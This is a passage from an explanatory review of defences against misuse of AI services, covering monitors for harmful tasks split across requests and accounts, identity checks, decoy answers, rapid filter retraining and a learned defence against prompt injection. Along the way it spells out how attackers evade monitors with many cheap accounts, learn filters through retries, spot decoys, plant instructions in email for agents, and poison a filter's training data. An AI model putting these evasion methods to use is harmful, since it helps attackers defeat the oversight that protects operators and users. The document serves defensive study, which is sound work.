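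The attacks also differed. Pratap and colleagues used role-play and invented personas from public sources, and they suggest that the parts of DecomposedHarm's tasks looked more suspicious on their own. The 78% that Pramod and colleagues' monitor caught without any history fits that explanation. The audit is therefore good evidence against adding up separate scores for polite requests, but weak evidence against the original design. Running the original monitor on the audit's conversations would show how much of the failure comes from the attacks.

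Isak and Dressman object to any single running score, because it discards details that later turn out to matter. Their system, Magnet, keeps an inventory for each user instead. Experts list in advance the components each kind of attack needs, and the system permanently marks each component the user obtains. It raises an alarm when a user has enough components from any one list. Harmless sessions cannot remove a mark, but the system can recognise only the kinds of attack that the experts have listed components for. Marks that never expire could also count against honest users, such as a web developer who asks for a login page in one month and code for sending emails in another.

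### Searching all traffic for a shared purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that looks for requests serving the same harmful goal anywhere in a service's traffic, without needing to know who sent them. A search for similar wording, like the similarity search that detects attacks on image classifiers, would not be enough, because requests that serve the same goal can have little in common. For example, a question about opening sentences and one about the causes of a war may both serve the same essay.

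TwinGate uses two encoders, neural networks that turn each request into a list of numbers. One represents literal meaning and needs no further training. Sun and colleagues trained the other to place requests with the same harmful goal close together. During training it also saw the complete harmful request, which gave the parts something in common to gather around. The training pushed harmless requests away from these groups but did not pull them towards one another, because that would have squeezed unrelated topics together and blurred the boundary. Each new request then goes through these steps:

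1. If its literal meaning nearly matches an earlier request, it gets the same verdict as that request. This protects common harmless questions from the stricter second check.
2. Otherwise, the system looks for the earlier request with the most similar purpose. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it blocks the new request.
3. The system stores both lists of numbers and the verdict for future comparisons.

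TwinGate caught over 76% of harmful goals that were not in its training data, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A goal counted as caught if the system blocked at least one of the parts it was split into. The first part normally gets through because there is nothing to match it with. In one test, the first block came at part 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

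A false positive rate of 0.2% per request is not directly comparable with the 10% per conversation that Pramod and colleagues allowed. Over seven harmless requests, it gives at most a 1.4% chance of a wrongful block if the errors are independent. Sun and colleagues also tested a rolling-window monitor based on the design by Chen's team, and its false positive rate was above 10%. But their test stream mixed requests from many users, so a window would have contained mostly unrelated material. A service that could link requests would not have to run the monitor on a mixed stream.

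TwinGate reduced an automated attack's success rate from 99% to about 9%, partly because the attacker's failed attempts also entered the store and made later ones easier to match. Rewording every request raised the success rate to 16%, and an attacker with a full copy of the system reached 18%. More attempts did not noticeably raise these rates.

TwinGate's designers ran all these tests, with the same attack program that had produced TwinGate's training examples. The detectors for image attacks also did well against their designers' own adaptive attacks before other people defeated them.

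The low false positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless traffic. Sun and colleagues removed any harmless data that its source or Llama Guard had marked as potentially unsafe, which presumably excluded many honest questions from virologists and security researchers. Brown and colleagues instead compared attackers with people asking about closely related dangerous subjects. Some of the difference between the two monitors' results must come from that choice, and neither test shows how the monitors would perform on a real mixture of users.

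TwinGate also has to store many past requests. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million, and a service with ten million requests a day would fill it in about 14 hours. Sun and colleagues could shrink the store to a quarter of the traffic by merging similar entries, with little loss of accuracy even when the attacker spaced the parts as far apart as possible. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar search followed by a classifier, but only as an aid to monitoring and triage, in part because the operator would have to keep and search sensitive histories.

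## What happens when the attacker uses many identities?

Brown and colleagues designed a buffer that stores each user's most suspicious requests, but it works only if each user keeps the same account. An attacker who opens a new account for each part of a harmful task leaves only one suspicious request in each buffer.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* shows what a defender can still achieve against an attacker who uses many identities. Bowen Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, posted it with four colleagues in August 2026.

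### Two ways to group the same requests

Sun's team distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect to each other, usually because they came through one account, but sometimes by their timing or network route. An access coalition is one person, or several people working together, who can combine a set of answers. A harmful task succeeds when one access coalition gets all the answers the task requires, whichever accounts they came through.

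There can be more linkable groups than access coalitions, or fewer. A pupil who uses four accounts to get an essay out of the homework program forms four linkable groups but one access coalition. A family that shares an account forms one linkable group, but several access coalitions if each member keeps the answers to themselves.

Suppose one pupil asks the four questions through four new accounts, while in another case four pupils who have never met ask one each. If the wording, timing and network routes are the same, the service receives exactly the same data in both cases. Any program it runs on that data must then give the same result, or the same odds of each result if the program uses random numbers. The service is therefore equally likely to block the last question whether it comes from the cheat or from an honest pupil.

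To tell the two situations apart, the operator needs information from outside the requests, such as an identity check or a reliable record of who received the answers. Scoring each request for suspicion, grouping requests by meaning, examining the model's internal activity and reading each answer before releasing it all start from the requests, so they give the same result in both situations.

The argument applies only if the attacker leaves no trace connecting the accounts. Real attackers often leave traces, and Sun's team lets the defender use all of them. Their limits concern the traces the attacker has not hidden.

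### The limit for a single attempt

A defender who can't tell attackers from honest users can still stop each attack by refusing everyone one part of the task. Suppose that, while the cheat is collecting the parts of an essay, ten honest pupils ask for the causes of the war, six for examples, three for an opening sentence and eight for help joining paragraphs. Refusing everyone who asks for an opening sentence stops the cheat and blocks the fewest harmless requests, three.

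If the school accepts only one wrongly blocked request on average, the program can make a secret random choice and refuse all requests for opening sentences one time in three. The cheat then succeeds two times in three. Sun's team proved that no defence can do better under these conditions. The lowest success rate that a defender can force on the attacker is

success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the number of harmless requests the defender expects to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In the school example, B is 1 and D is 3. With several tasks, the formula gives the attacker's chance of success on the least protected one. The proof assumes that for each attack request there is at least one harmless request for the same part, and that the defender cannot tell which is the attack.

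The team applied the formula to 91 programming tasks with 365 parts, about four per task. With one matching harmless request for each part, stopping every attack means blocking one part per task, which also blocks 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%. If the operator refuses to block more than 1% of harmless requests, B is 3.65. Dividing that by 91 gives the share of attacks stopped, 4%, so 96% still succeed.

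The team's full collection has 11,393 harmless requests, between 10 and 53 for each part. With this collection, full protection requires blocking 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.5%. If blocking is capped at 1% of harmless requests, the attacker's success rate is 94%.

### What retries change

An attacker who can repeat a blocked request makes protection more expensive. The defender now has to block every attempt at one part of the task. Honest users who want the same thing also try again, so the defender has to refuse them repeatedly too. If everyone gets up to R attempts, the limit becomes

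success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

where β is the share of matching harmless requests that the defender blocks, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every task if nobody could retry. In the first example d is 25% and β is 1%. With five attempts, the lower part of the fraction comes to about 1.24, so the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time.

That rise depends on how the operator measures harm to honest users. The formula treats five refusals of one honest user as five blocked requests. An operator could instead count the honest users who never get an answer. If the operator caps that group at 1% of honest users, the limit stays at 96% however many attempts the attacker has.

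### When newcomers stand out

So far, honest users have looked as new to the service as the attacker. If honest users instead return under stable identities, while the attacker uses a new one for each request, the defender can pick one part of each task and block the first request for that part from any identity it hasn't seen before.

In the most favourable arrangement the team considered, all the harmless requests for a part come from one recognisable group, such as a company with a single account. The defender then stops every attacker who has only one attempt, while honest users lose one request per task, or 91 of 11,393 (0.8%).

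The protection weakens quickly if the attacker can retry, because the defender must keep blocking newcomers after their first request. The table gives the lowest success rates that the formula allows when the defender blocks 1% of the 11,393 harmless requests and counts every refusal.

| Attempts at each part | Honest users always look new | Honest users return under stable identities |
|---|---|---|
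| 1 | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |
| 16 | over 99% | 92% |

Real traffic probably falls between the two columns. When the team assigned honest requests to identities at random, the attacker's median success rate against a defence that blocked newcomers was 80% with one attempt and 99% with sixteen.

The attacker also learns from retries which combination of wording, language, timing, account age and filler requests gets through. The defender learns much less from the same refusals, because it doesn't know whether each one stopped an attacker or an honest user.

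Suppose the best combination gets each of four parts through half the time. The attacker then obtains all four 6% of the time with one attempt at each part, and 88% of the time with five. To prevent this, the defender has to block at least one part in every combination, which also denies that part to honest users who need it.

The team simulated this kind of learning in 3,072 settings. An attacker who kept to one combination succeeded 47.2% of the time in the median setting. An attacker who saw only whether each request passed reached 99.4% by using Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours options that have worked while still trying others. Knowing in advance how often each combination would pass raised the success rate only slightly, to 99.8%.

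### Ten defences and 11,393 harmless requests

The formulas describe an ideal defender that knows exactly which part of a task each request supplies. To see how real monitors compare, Sun's team started with 500 invented malicious programming tasks. They kept those that two commercial models refused outright and that the attacker's own model, which was downloadable and had no safeguards, could finish only by splitting them into two to six requests to a commercial model.

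For 91 of these tasks, the team could also produce at least ten harmless requests for every part. A language model rewrote each attack request to fit an innocent setting, and the team kept the rewrite only if the answer to it passed the same software tests.

One of the ten defences was a baseline that blocked nothing. Eight were monitors, including versions of TwinGate and of the sequential monitor from Chen's team. The tenth had an exact list of which request supplied which part. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

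The best monitor that stayed within both caps let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. On eleven groups of tasks that no defence had been trained on, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two.

The tenth defence shows that better recognition would not have been enough. When it kept one record of the parts released to anyone, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22% of the matching harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each identity, it blocked no harmless requests and stopped no attacks.

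The scores of the individual monitors are less informative. Four of them relied on a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the harmless requests the question came after that point. The TwinGate version read less than 5% of each request. The team repaired it, but still found no setting that stopped attacks within the caps. A stronger monitor would probably recognise more parts, but the same limit would still apply as long as honest strangers ask for those parts too.

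How often users combine their answers on a real service is unknown. Public data don't show who does this, so the team made the matching requests itself and assigned the attacker's role evenly among them. The experiment therefore tests what follows from the assumption, but provides little evidence of how often the assumption holds. All the tasks are synthetic, new identities cost the attacker nothing, and the results come from a single preprint.

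If few honest users need the parts of a harmful task, a defence can block a tiny share of harmless requests across the whole service. In one simulated mixture of traffic, only 0.061% of harmless requests matched any such part. A perfect recogniser with a single record could stop every attack in that simulation by blocking about one harmless request in 6,400. Sun's team objects that this figure understates the burden on people with a legitimate need for those parts, because the defence still refuses a quarter of their requests. An operator trying to prevent a catastrophe might accept that, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary fraud.

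### A monitor that did catch attacks across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. In its experiments, a freely downloadable model split difficult hacking exercises into parts and passed the parts, described as ordinary engineering jobs, to GPT-5.2 agents under separate accounts. The downloadable model solved 37% to 40% of the exercises with this help, but none in a standard agent set-up. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

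Their own monitor groups similar conversations from all accounts and sends a group to a language model for review when several conversations in it look moderately suspicious. It caught the attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for 99% of traffic. In two months of testing by people who knew how it worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

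The two teams hid their attacks in very different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and web sessions, which seldom resemble parts of a hacking exercise, but the monitor's advantage still shrank as they added more of these sessions. Sun's team surrounded each attack request with harmless requests for the same function, and their version of this monitor blocked nothing. An operator can therefore expect to find attacks split across accounts when honest requests of the same kind are rare. When such requests are common, the operator needs a way to link the accounts.

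### Making new identities cost more

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises two older results. Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, a system cannot prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. Friedman and Resnick showed that when new names are easy to get, everyone has to distrust newcomers, which is wasteful because most newcomers are honest. An AI company can act as the central authority for its own service and either make identities hard to get or check who holds them.

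Many online services ask for a phone number, which is a weak barrier. Getting a fake account past this check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. At the US price, an attacker could send each part of a four-part task from a new account for about $1. Five attempts at every part, each from a new account, would cost about $5, or about $99 at the Japanese price.

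These are averages over more than 500 social media and commercial platforms, so AI services may differ. The purchased numbers also don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

The cost per account falls further if the attacker can use one phone number for several accounts. If a number costs $1 and each account needs another $0.10 of work, five accounts cost $5.50 with separate numbers but $1.50 with a shared one. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates from published prices that estimates which assume a separate number for each account overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. It also cites an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers shared by five or more accounts.

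A service could charge more for every account, but honest users would have to pay more too. Maleki and colleagues recall a similar problem with a proposal to stop spam by requiring the sender's computer to do some computation for each email. Spammers used large numbers of hijacked computers, so any requirement heavy enough to deter them would also have burdened honest senders. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number avoids this problem, because someone who wants only one account pays no more than before.

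### A network of 24,000 false accounts

Attackers have already used false accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, an average of roughly 700 per account. DeepSeek allegedly had over 150,000 of these exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. According to the report, their aim was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

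Anthropic says the companies gained access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. New accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. The service therefore faced both grouping problems, because one actor used many accounts and shared a reseller with many other actors.

Anthropic still linked the accounts, mostly through shared payment methods, related network addresses, synchronised timing and other companies' reports of the same actors, rather than through the wording of the prompts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running.

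Just Security repeats Anthropic's figures and adds that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. That supports the general pattern, but the account numbers still come only from Anthropic and cover only the networks it found. Millions of similar prompts leave much more evidence than a harmful task split into four parts, so Anthropic's success in finding these networks doesn't show that an operator could link the accounts behind a small split attack.

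### Identity checks and trusted access

An identity check can limit how many accounts one person holds. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks "for a few use cases", in which users may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Singh, in Business Standard in 2025, describes a similar OpenAI scheme for access to its most advanced models, in which one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an attacker with a single ID would have to wait 270 days after verifying the first organisation to verify a fourth.

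A limit on accounts has to be strict to help against split tasks. The tasks in the Sun team's benchmark have two to six parts, so an attacker with six accounts could send each part from a different one. If attackers are limited to one account each, they have to send all the parts where a monitor can read them together, or find other people's accounts to use.

Accounts that have already passed an identity check are for sale on at least some platforms. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a seller of TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's national identity check. A buyer doesn't have to show any ID, so the check raises the price of an account but doesn't reveal who is using it.

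A service can link a user's requests without knowing the user's name. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that governments check identities and issue each person a limited number of tokens per website and period, with no personal data in the tokens. It also describes an existing design, SyRA, that gives each person one pseudonym per service. A monitor could use this pseudonym to group all of a person's requests to one service, but not to track the person across services. An attacker could therefore still split a task between different AI companies.

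Trusted-access programmes instead reserve sensitive help for vetted users, such as security researchers. This deliberately creates the favourable case in the theory, in which honest users have stable identities and the service can refuse strangers. The operator need only restrict one part of each harmful task, and should choose the part that the fewest honest strangers need. But where every part is an ordinary programming job, any restriction turns away many people who have no reason to apply for vetting.

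The programmes also attract impostors. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up organisations, and that it has strengthened verification for all three.

### In prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim

In a prompt injection, the only account in the AI company's records is the victim's. A monitor that counts alarms per account therefore spreads one attacker's attempts over many victims, and suspending accounts with too many alarms punishes the people under attack. Identity checks on users don't help either, because they identify only the victim.

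The operator has to link attempts through the source of the planted text, so the agent's software must record where each passage came from, such as the sender of an email, the address of a web page or the author of a code change. The monitor can then count alarms per source across all customers. If one sender emails a hidden instruction to a thousand customers and a filter catches half the copies, each customer has at most one alarm, but the sender has about 500.

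Sources are as hard to group as accounts. An attacker can send each message from a new email address, and some mail systems let senders forge the address. A web address may be too broad a grouping, because an instruction hidden in a comment on a popular site shares its address with thousands of harmless comments.

However, the limits that Sun's team proved should matter less here, because they depend on honest people making the same requests as the attacker. Honest people rarely email an agent instructions to forward its user's files to a stranger. An instruction to steal data also has to include a destination, so a monitor could link messages from different senders that contain the same one. The attacker would then need a new destination as well as a new sender for each message. None of the experiments described here tested this, so it's unclear how much it would slow an attacker down.

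## What should the defender do after an alarm?

An alarm protects people only if the operator acts on it, but most actions give the attacker information. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, point out that automated attack programs use refusals to turn weak requests into stronger ones. In the simulation by Sun's team, learning only whether each request was allowed or blocked roughly doubled the attacker's median success rate.

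A user can learn about the filter from a refusal, because it arrives within seconds of the request that caused it. An alarm from a monitor that watches the whole account can stay secret until the operator does something the user notices. The operator therefore has more freedom in how it responds to a suspicious account than to a single harmful request.

### Refusing, handing over and slowing down

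Refusing at once keeps the harmful help from the attacker, but it also gives the clearest possible signal that the attempt was detected. An honest user who is wrongly flagged loses one answer and will probably rephrase the question, which makes that user look more like an attacker.

A model can also answer only the safe part of a request. In its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. A partial answer is a less obvious signal than a refusal, but a careful attacker can still see what is missing.

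The defender can also pass the request to a different model. The system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a safeguard on the development of frontier language models that switches to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 was then the company's most capable generally available model. An honest user who triggers the switch by mistake therefore gets weaker help instead of none. An attacker also gets a reply, but the attack may or may not work on the second model.

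Slowing an account down reduces the number of answers it gets per day, but each answer is as informative as before. The UK's AI Security Institute reported searches of over 600,000 queries, each of which would take about a week at one query per second and almost 14 months at one per minute. An attacker with a hundred accounts could finish the slower search in about four days. After a mistaken alarm, someone in a chat would wait a minute per answer, which is tolerable, but an agent that calls the model 200 times for one job would need more than three extra hours.

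### Closing the account after several flags

Closing an account ends the attempts made through it. But the attacker also learns that something in the recent requests triggered the closure, and an attacker who loses several accounts, each after its third refusal, can guess the rule.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a rule could help, using an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a secret password. The game labels attacks reliably, because a player who enters the right password must have got past the defence. In October and November 2024, the study collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, or about eight prompts per session. A session was one player's attempt at one level.

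Many tests of defences count only blocked attacks. Pfister and colleagues model attackers and honest users separately and score a defence on both:

value = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

Security is the share of attackers who never succeed, and usefulness is the share of honest sessions that finish without a block. The operator chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much honest users' interests count, and scores each rule as (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness. Suppose closing sessions after three flags gives 90% security and 80% usefulness, while closing them after ten gives 70% and 95%. The stricter rule scores higher when λ is 0.3 (0.87 against 0.78), and the looser rule scores higher when λ is 0.8 (0.90 against 0.82).

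The game's hardest level combined a detailed system prompt, a search for forbidden words and a second language model that checked for malicious behaviour. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it got the password, depending on the version of the game. Pfister and colleagues then took the attacks that none of the separate defences had caught and calculated how many the defence would have stopped by closing each session after a fixed number of flags. Closing the session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of them, because the players had triggered the defence several times before they found a prompt that worked.

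The players faced no such limit when they wrote these prompts. If they had known about one, they could have tried fewer risky prompts or started again under a new identity, so the figure probably overstates the benefit against an adaptive attacker. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that a password game is a narrow test.

The harm to honest users is also uncertain. The team estimated it with artificial sessions, built from 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious. These sessions exaggerate the harm to ordinary users, who seldom send such prompts. Each session was also a random mixture of prompts, which hides how much the harm can differ between users. In the earlier example, the false positive rate was 0.1% for an ordinary user and 5% for a virologist. At those rates, the ordinary user has about a one in 900,000 chance of reaching three flags in a session of 20 requests, and the virologist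 has a 7.5% chance. Over twenty such sessions, the virologist has a 79% chance of losing at least one. Losing a conversation is annoying, but an operator that closed the whole account under the same rule would soon lose most of its virologists.

### Closing accounts later

An operator can leave a suspicious account open and close it later, along with many others. Companies that run online games use such "ban waves" against cheating software. An attacker whose account closes immediately after a request has a good idea which request was responsible, but if the account closes after 200 requests, any of them could be the cause.

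An attacker using one account at a time would need several rounds of bans to find which of the 200 requests caused the ban, but an attacker with eight accounts could do it in one round by sending a different selection of the requests from each and noting which accounts are closed. This works only if a single request can cause a ban. A rule that requires several flags, or that closes accounts partly at random, is harder to work out.

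Delaying a ban gives the attacker more attempts. If bans are issued weekly, someone who makes 100 attempts a day can make 700 before being banned, so the filter has to keep refusing harmful requests in the meantime. The delay hides only the rule for closing accounts, so each refusal still reveals something about the filter. The delay also gives the operator time to find honest users it has flagged by mistake. Any it misses lose their accounts without knowing which request they need to explain.

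### Sending the account to a person

A human reviewer can study an account without alerting the attacker. But the large service in the earlier example has 10,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take over 800 hours. The operator therefore has to reserve reviewers for accounts with several flags or for the most dangerous subjects.

Reviewers who read only the requests face the same difficulty as the monitor. They can do better by asking the user for evidence, such as proof of employment, but asking tells the user that there was an alarm. Review also intrudes on the privacy of honest users, because a stranger reads their conversations before clearing them.

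### Returning a decoy

A decoy is a harmless answer that looks like the harmful one the attacker wanted. Zhao and colleagues built a defence called ProAct that uses decoys to make an automated search stop too early:

1. A language model checks whether the protected model has refused a request for safety reasons.
2. If it has, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a decoy. It does not see the original wording, which reduces the risk that it will provide real help.
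3. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like detailed, harmful help. If it doesn't, the second model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The team tested ProAct against four attack programs. PAIR, TAP and DAGR search for a single request that works, while X-Teaming holds a whole conversation. The table gives the share of harmful tasks on which each program succeeded, averaged over six models and four sets of tasks.

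| Attack program | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 0.6% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

In the best individual result, TAP's success rate fell from 94% to zero. The strongest program kept about half of its success rate. One likely reason is that decoys appear only after a refusal, so a conversation that misleads the model without causing a refusal never triggers them. ProAct did better against X-Teaming when a separate filter on the model's answers could also trigger decoys. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on the task set, with the filter alone, and on 2% or less when decoys were added.

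These attackers were easy to fool. Zhao and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to run the attack programs, to judge for them whether an answer was harmful, and to write and check the decoys. A decoy had therefore usually already passed a check by the attacker's model, though under different instructions. Many decoys hid meaningless text in a simple code, such as emoji or Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), so an attacker who decoded the text would find nothing useful.

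Decoys are most useful where help is hard to verify, because a careful attacker checks the answers and keeps searching. Suppose that 1% of attempts get real help, the model refuses the rest, and nine in ten refusals include a convincing decoy. The attacker then receives about 90 decoys for each real answer. If the attacker wanted a computer program, running all of them may take minutes. If checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment, 90 decoys could make the search hopeless.

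Attackers who know that decoys exist will look for them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test with honeypots, which are fake computer systems that defenders set up to attract intruders. An automated hacking agent identified them correctly in 97% of cases when its instructions listed what to look for, and in 19% without the list. The test used honeypots rather than fake answers, but the result suggests that defenders can greatly overestimate the value of deception if they test it against attackers who don't expect it.

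Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine decoys with delay in *HoneyTrap*. Their system first gives vague replies, then evasive suggestions that seem useful, while another component records the attacker's behaviour. They report that it reduced attack success rates by an average of 69% compared with other defences, on models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that it held up against an adaptive attacker. Their measure of the attacker's resource use rose by 149%, but an increase of that size would matter little to someone whose whole search costs a few dollars.

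A mistaken decoy can do more harm than a mistaken refusal. A virologist who receives a decoy has a false answer designed to be convincing, and so has less reason to look elsewhere than after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct caused no loss of quality on a standard test of instruction following. But ProAct acts only when the model refuses, so a test of ordinary instructions can't measure the harm to honest users whose requests it refuses. Users who learned that the service sometimes deceives people would also have reason to doubt its genuine answers.

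### What OpenAI and Anthropic do to accounts

OpenAI may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop that user from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of an OpenAI post. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Anthropic may act against violations of its usage rules, terms of service or supported-regions policy, so the total does not show how many of these users were looking for jailbreaks.

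Closing large numbers of accounts does not by itself keep attackers out, because they can buy new ones from resellers of fraudulent accounts. A ban is more useful if the operator can also recognise the attacker's next account, so OpenAI's attempts to find a user's other accounts matter as much as the first closure.

### Training a filter on the attacks it missed

The operator can also use the attempts themselves to improve the filter. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed doing this within a short time of the first successful attack, instead of trying to build a filter that resists every attack from the start. Their best method works as follows:

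1. The operator finds a successful jailbreak after the event, for example by checking the model's answers.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, which use the same trick to ask for different kinds of harmful help.
3. The operator trains the filter on these variants and on harmless requests.
4. The operator adjusts the threshold so that the new filter refuses about as many harmless requests as the old one.

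Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three protected models. For each strategy, they trained the filter, Llama Guard 2, on up to 1,000 variants of one observed example. Attack success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 on new requests that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on versions of the strategies that were not in the training data, such as one that used Morse code instead of a simple letter cipher.

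Suppose an attack worked half the time, so that an attacker needed two attempts on average to succeed. A 240-fold reduction in that success rate would raise the average to 480 attempts, but a 15-fold reduction would raise it to only 30. An attacker who can modify a familiar attack therefore still has a realistic chance of succeeding, although the extra attempts give the operator more opportunities to notice the attack and update the filter again.

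Without the variants, the average success rate across familiar and modified attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the language model made 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy. But every modified attack in the test was related to one the operator had already observed, so the results don't show how well the filter would stop an entirely new strategy. Attackers in the test also couldn't search for weaknesses in the updated filter.

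The method also works only after an attack has succeeded and someone has noticed it. Peng and colleagues consider it most suitable when a single failure does little harm, because the operator can then repair the filter before the damage grows. It would be a poor main defence if one answer could help someone cause a catastrophe. It would also miss a decomposition attack in which no individual answer looks harmful, because the operator would find no jailbreak to learn from.

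*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic uses rapid response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models. The method has therefore moved from a benchmark to a deployed service.

### Keeping a library of attacks on an agent

Prompt injection calls for different responses, because the account belongs to the victim. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns from past encounters without retraining a model, and also tries to learn what a particular user would allow. For example, a user may ask an agent to handle all requests for a report but expect it to check before sending the report outside the company. If an outsider emails to ask for a copy, sending one fits the user's instruction, so a monitor that only checks whether actions serve the stated task would allow it.

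AgentAntibody keeps a library of records, which the team calls antibodies. Each record describes what an attack tries to make the agent do, how it tries to persuade the agent and how it affects the user's task. It leaves out names and addresses, so that it can match the same trick in a different message. When the agent reads new text, a language model scores the text's similarity to a record on each of the three descriptions, from 0 to 1. The system then calculates

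confidence = average of the three scores × G

G is zero if the text meets any of the record's exceptions. Otherwise, G is the share of the record's required conditions that the text meets. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 and the text meets three of four conditions, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. The record matches if the confidence reaches the record's threshold.

A match triggers the response stored in that record. The system can remove the suspicious passage, forbid one action, change the agent's plan or ask the user to confirm. When Weng and colleagues made the system abandon the whole task instead, the agent was hardly safer but far less useful. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 57.5% to 13.8% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and from 99% to 21% on the team's own benchmark, which contains cases like the outsider's email.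 The attack success rate fell by one percentage point on AgentDojo and did not change on the team's benchmark.

When the user reports that an attack succeeded, the system adds a record to the library if none matched. If a record matched but the response failed, the system strengthens that record. If the user reports a false alarm, the system narrows the record or adds an exception.

Weng and colleagues started with an empty library and tested the agent on each attack before using that attack to update the library. On average across three benchmarks, 35% of the first five attacks succeeded, compared with 6.1% of all eighty, which implies a success rate of about 4% over the last 75. By the end, the library held an average of only 2.4 records. On the team's own benchmark, storing the exact text of past attacks let every attack succeed, while the full system let 2.5% succeed.

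The attacks were new to the library, but the team drew them at random from fixed collections. Two or three records would hardly have been enough if the attacks had used many different tricks. The results varied with the agent's model and the tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer and less predictable tasks, 18.8% of all attacks and 12% of the last fifty succeeded. An attacker who studied the library's behaviour and changed tricks could probably keep the success rate higher.

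The system can learn from a missed attack only if the user notices it. An attack that leaves no sign in the agent's final answer, like most of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues counted, would add nothing to the library and could work again the next day. Weng and colleagues allowed at most ten user reports of each kind per scenario, which is a realistic number, but real users would overlook some attacks and misjudge others.

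### Can attackers corrupt what the defence learns?

A defence that learns from attacks takes part of its training data from attackers. Huang and colleagues showed that this is a practical danger for rapid response. By submitting jailbreaks that corrupted 1% of a filter's training data, they could make the filter wrongly block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. An attacker could use this to cut off a group of honest users, or to leave the operator with a filter that seems to work but has a gap.

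An operator can test each updated filter on a fixed collection of harmless requests and known attacks before using it. This should reveal a filter that blocks a large share of ordinary traffic, but it may miss damage limited to one subject or company name. Huang and colleagues note that narrower targets are harder for the operator to notice. More thorough tests and human checks of the training data would help, but they take time, and the original jailbreak keeps working until the new filter is in use.

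AgentAntibody checks each proposed change to its library. It removes specific names, addresses and document identifiers from the part of a record used for matching, then replays the reported event to confirm that the new record handles it as the user's report requires. A blocked attack cannot change a record's response or threshold without a user report. These rules limit what planted text can do directly, but the main experiments did not include an attacker who tried to corrupt the library. The checks also assume that the user's report is correct. If a message persuaded the user to report a justified block as a false alarm, the system would add an exception for the attack, and the replay would confirm that the exception worked.

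## Why can random choice help a defender who must move first?

Rapid response and AgentAntibody improve a defence only after someone has noticed an attack. A randomised defence can stop an attack on its first use, even if the attacker knows every option the defender might choose, because the attacker cannot see the random choice in advance.

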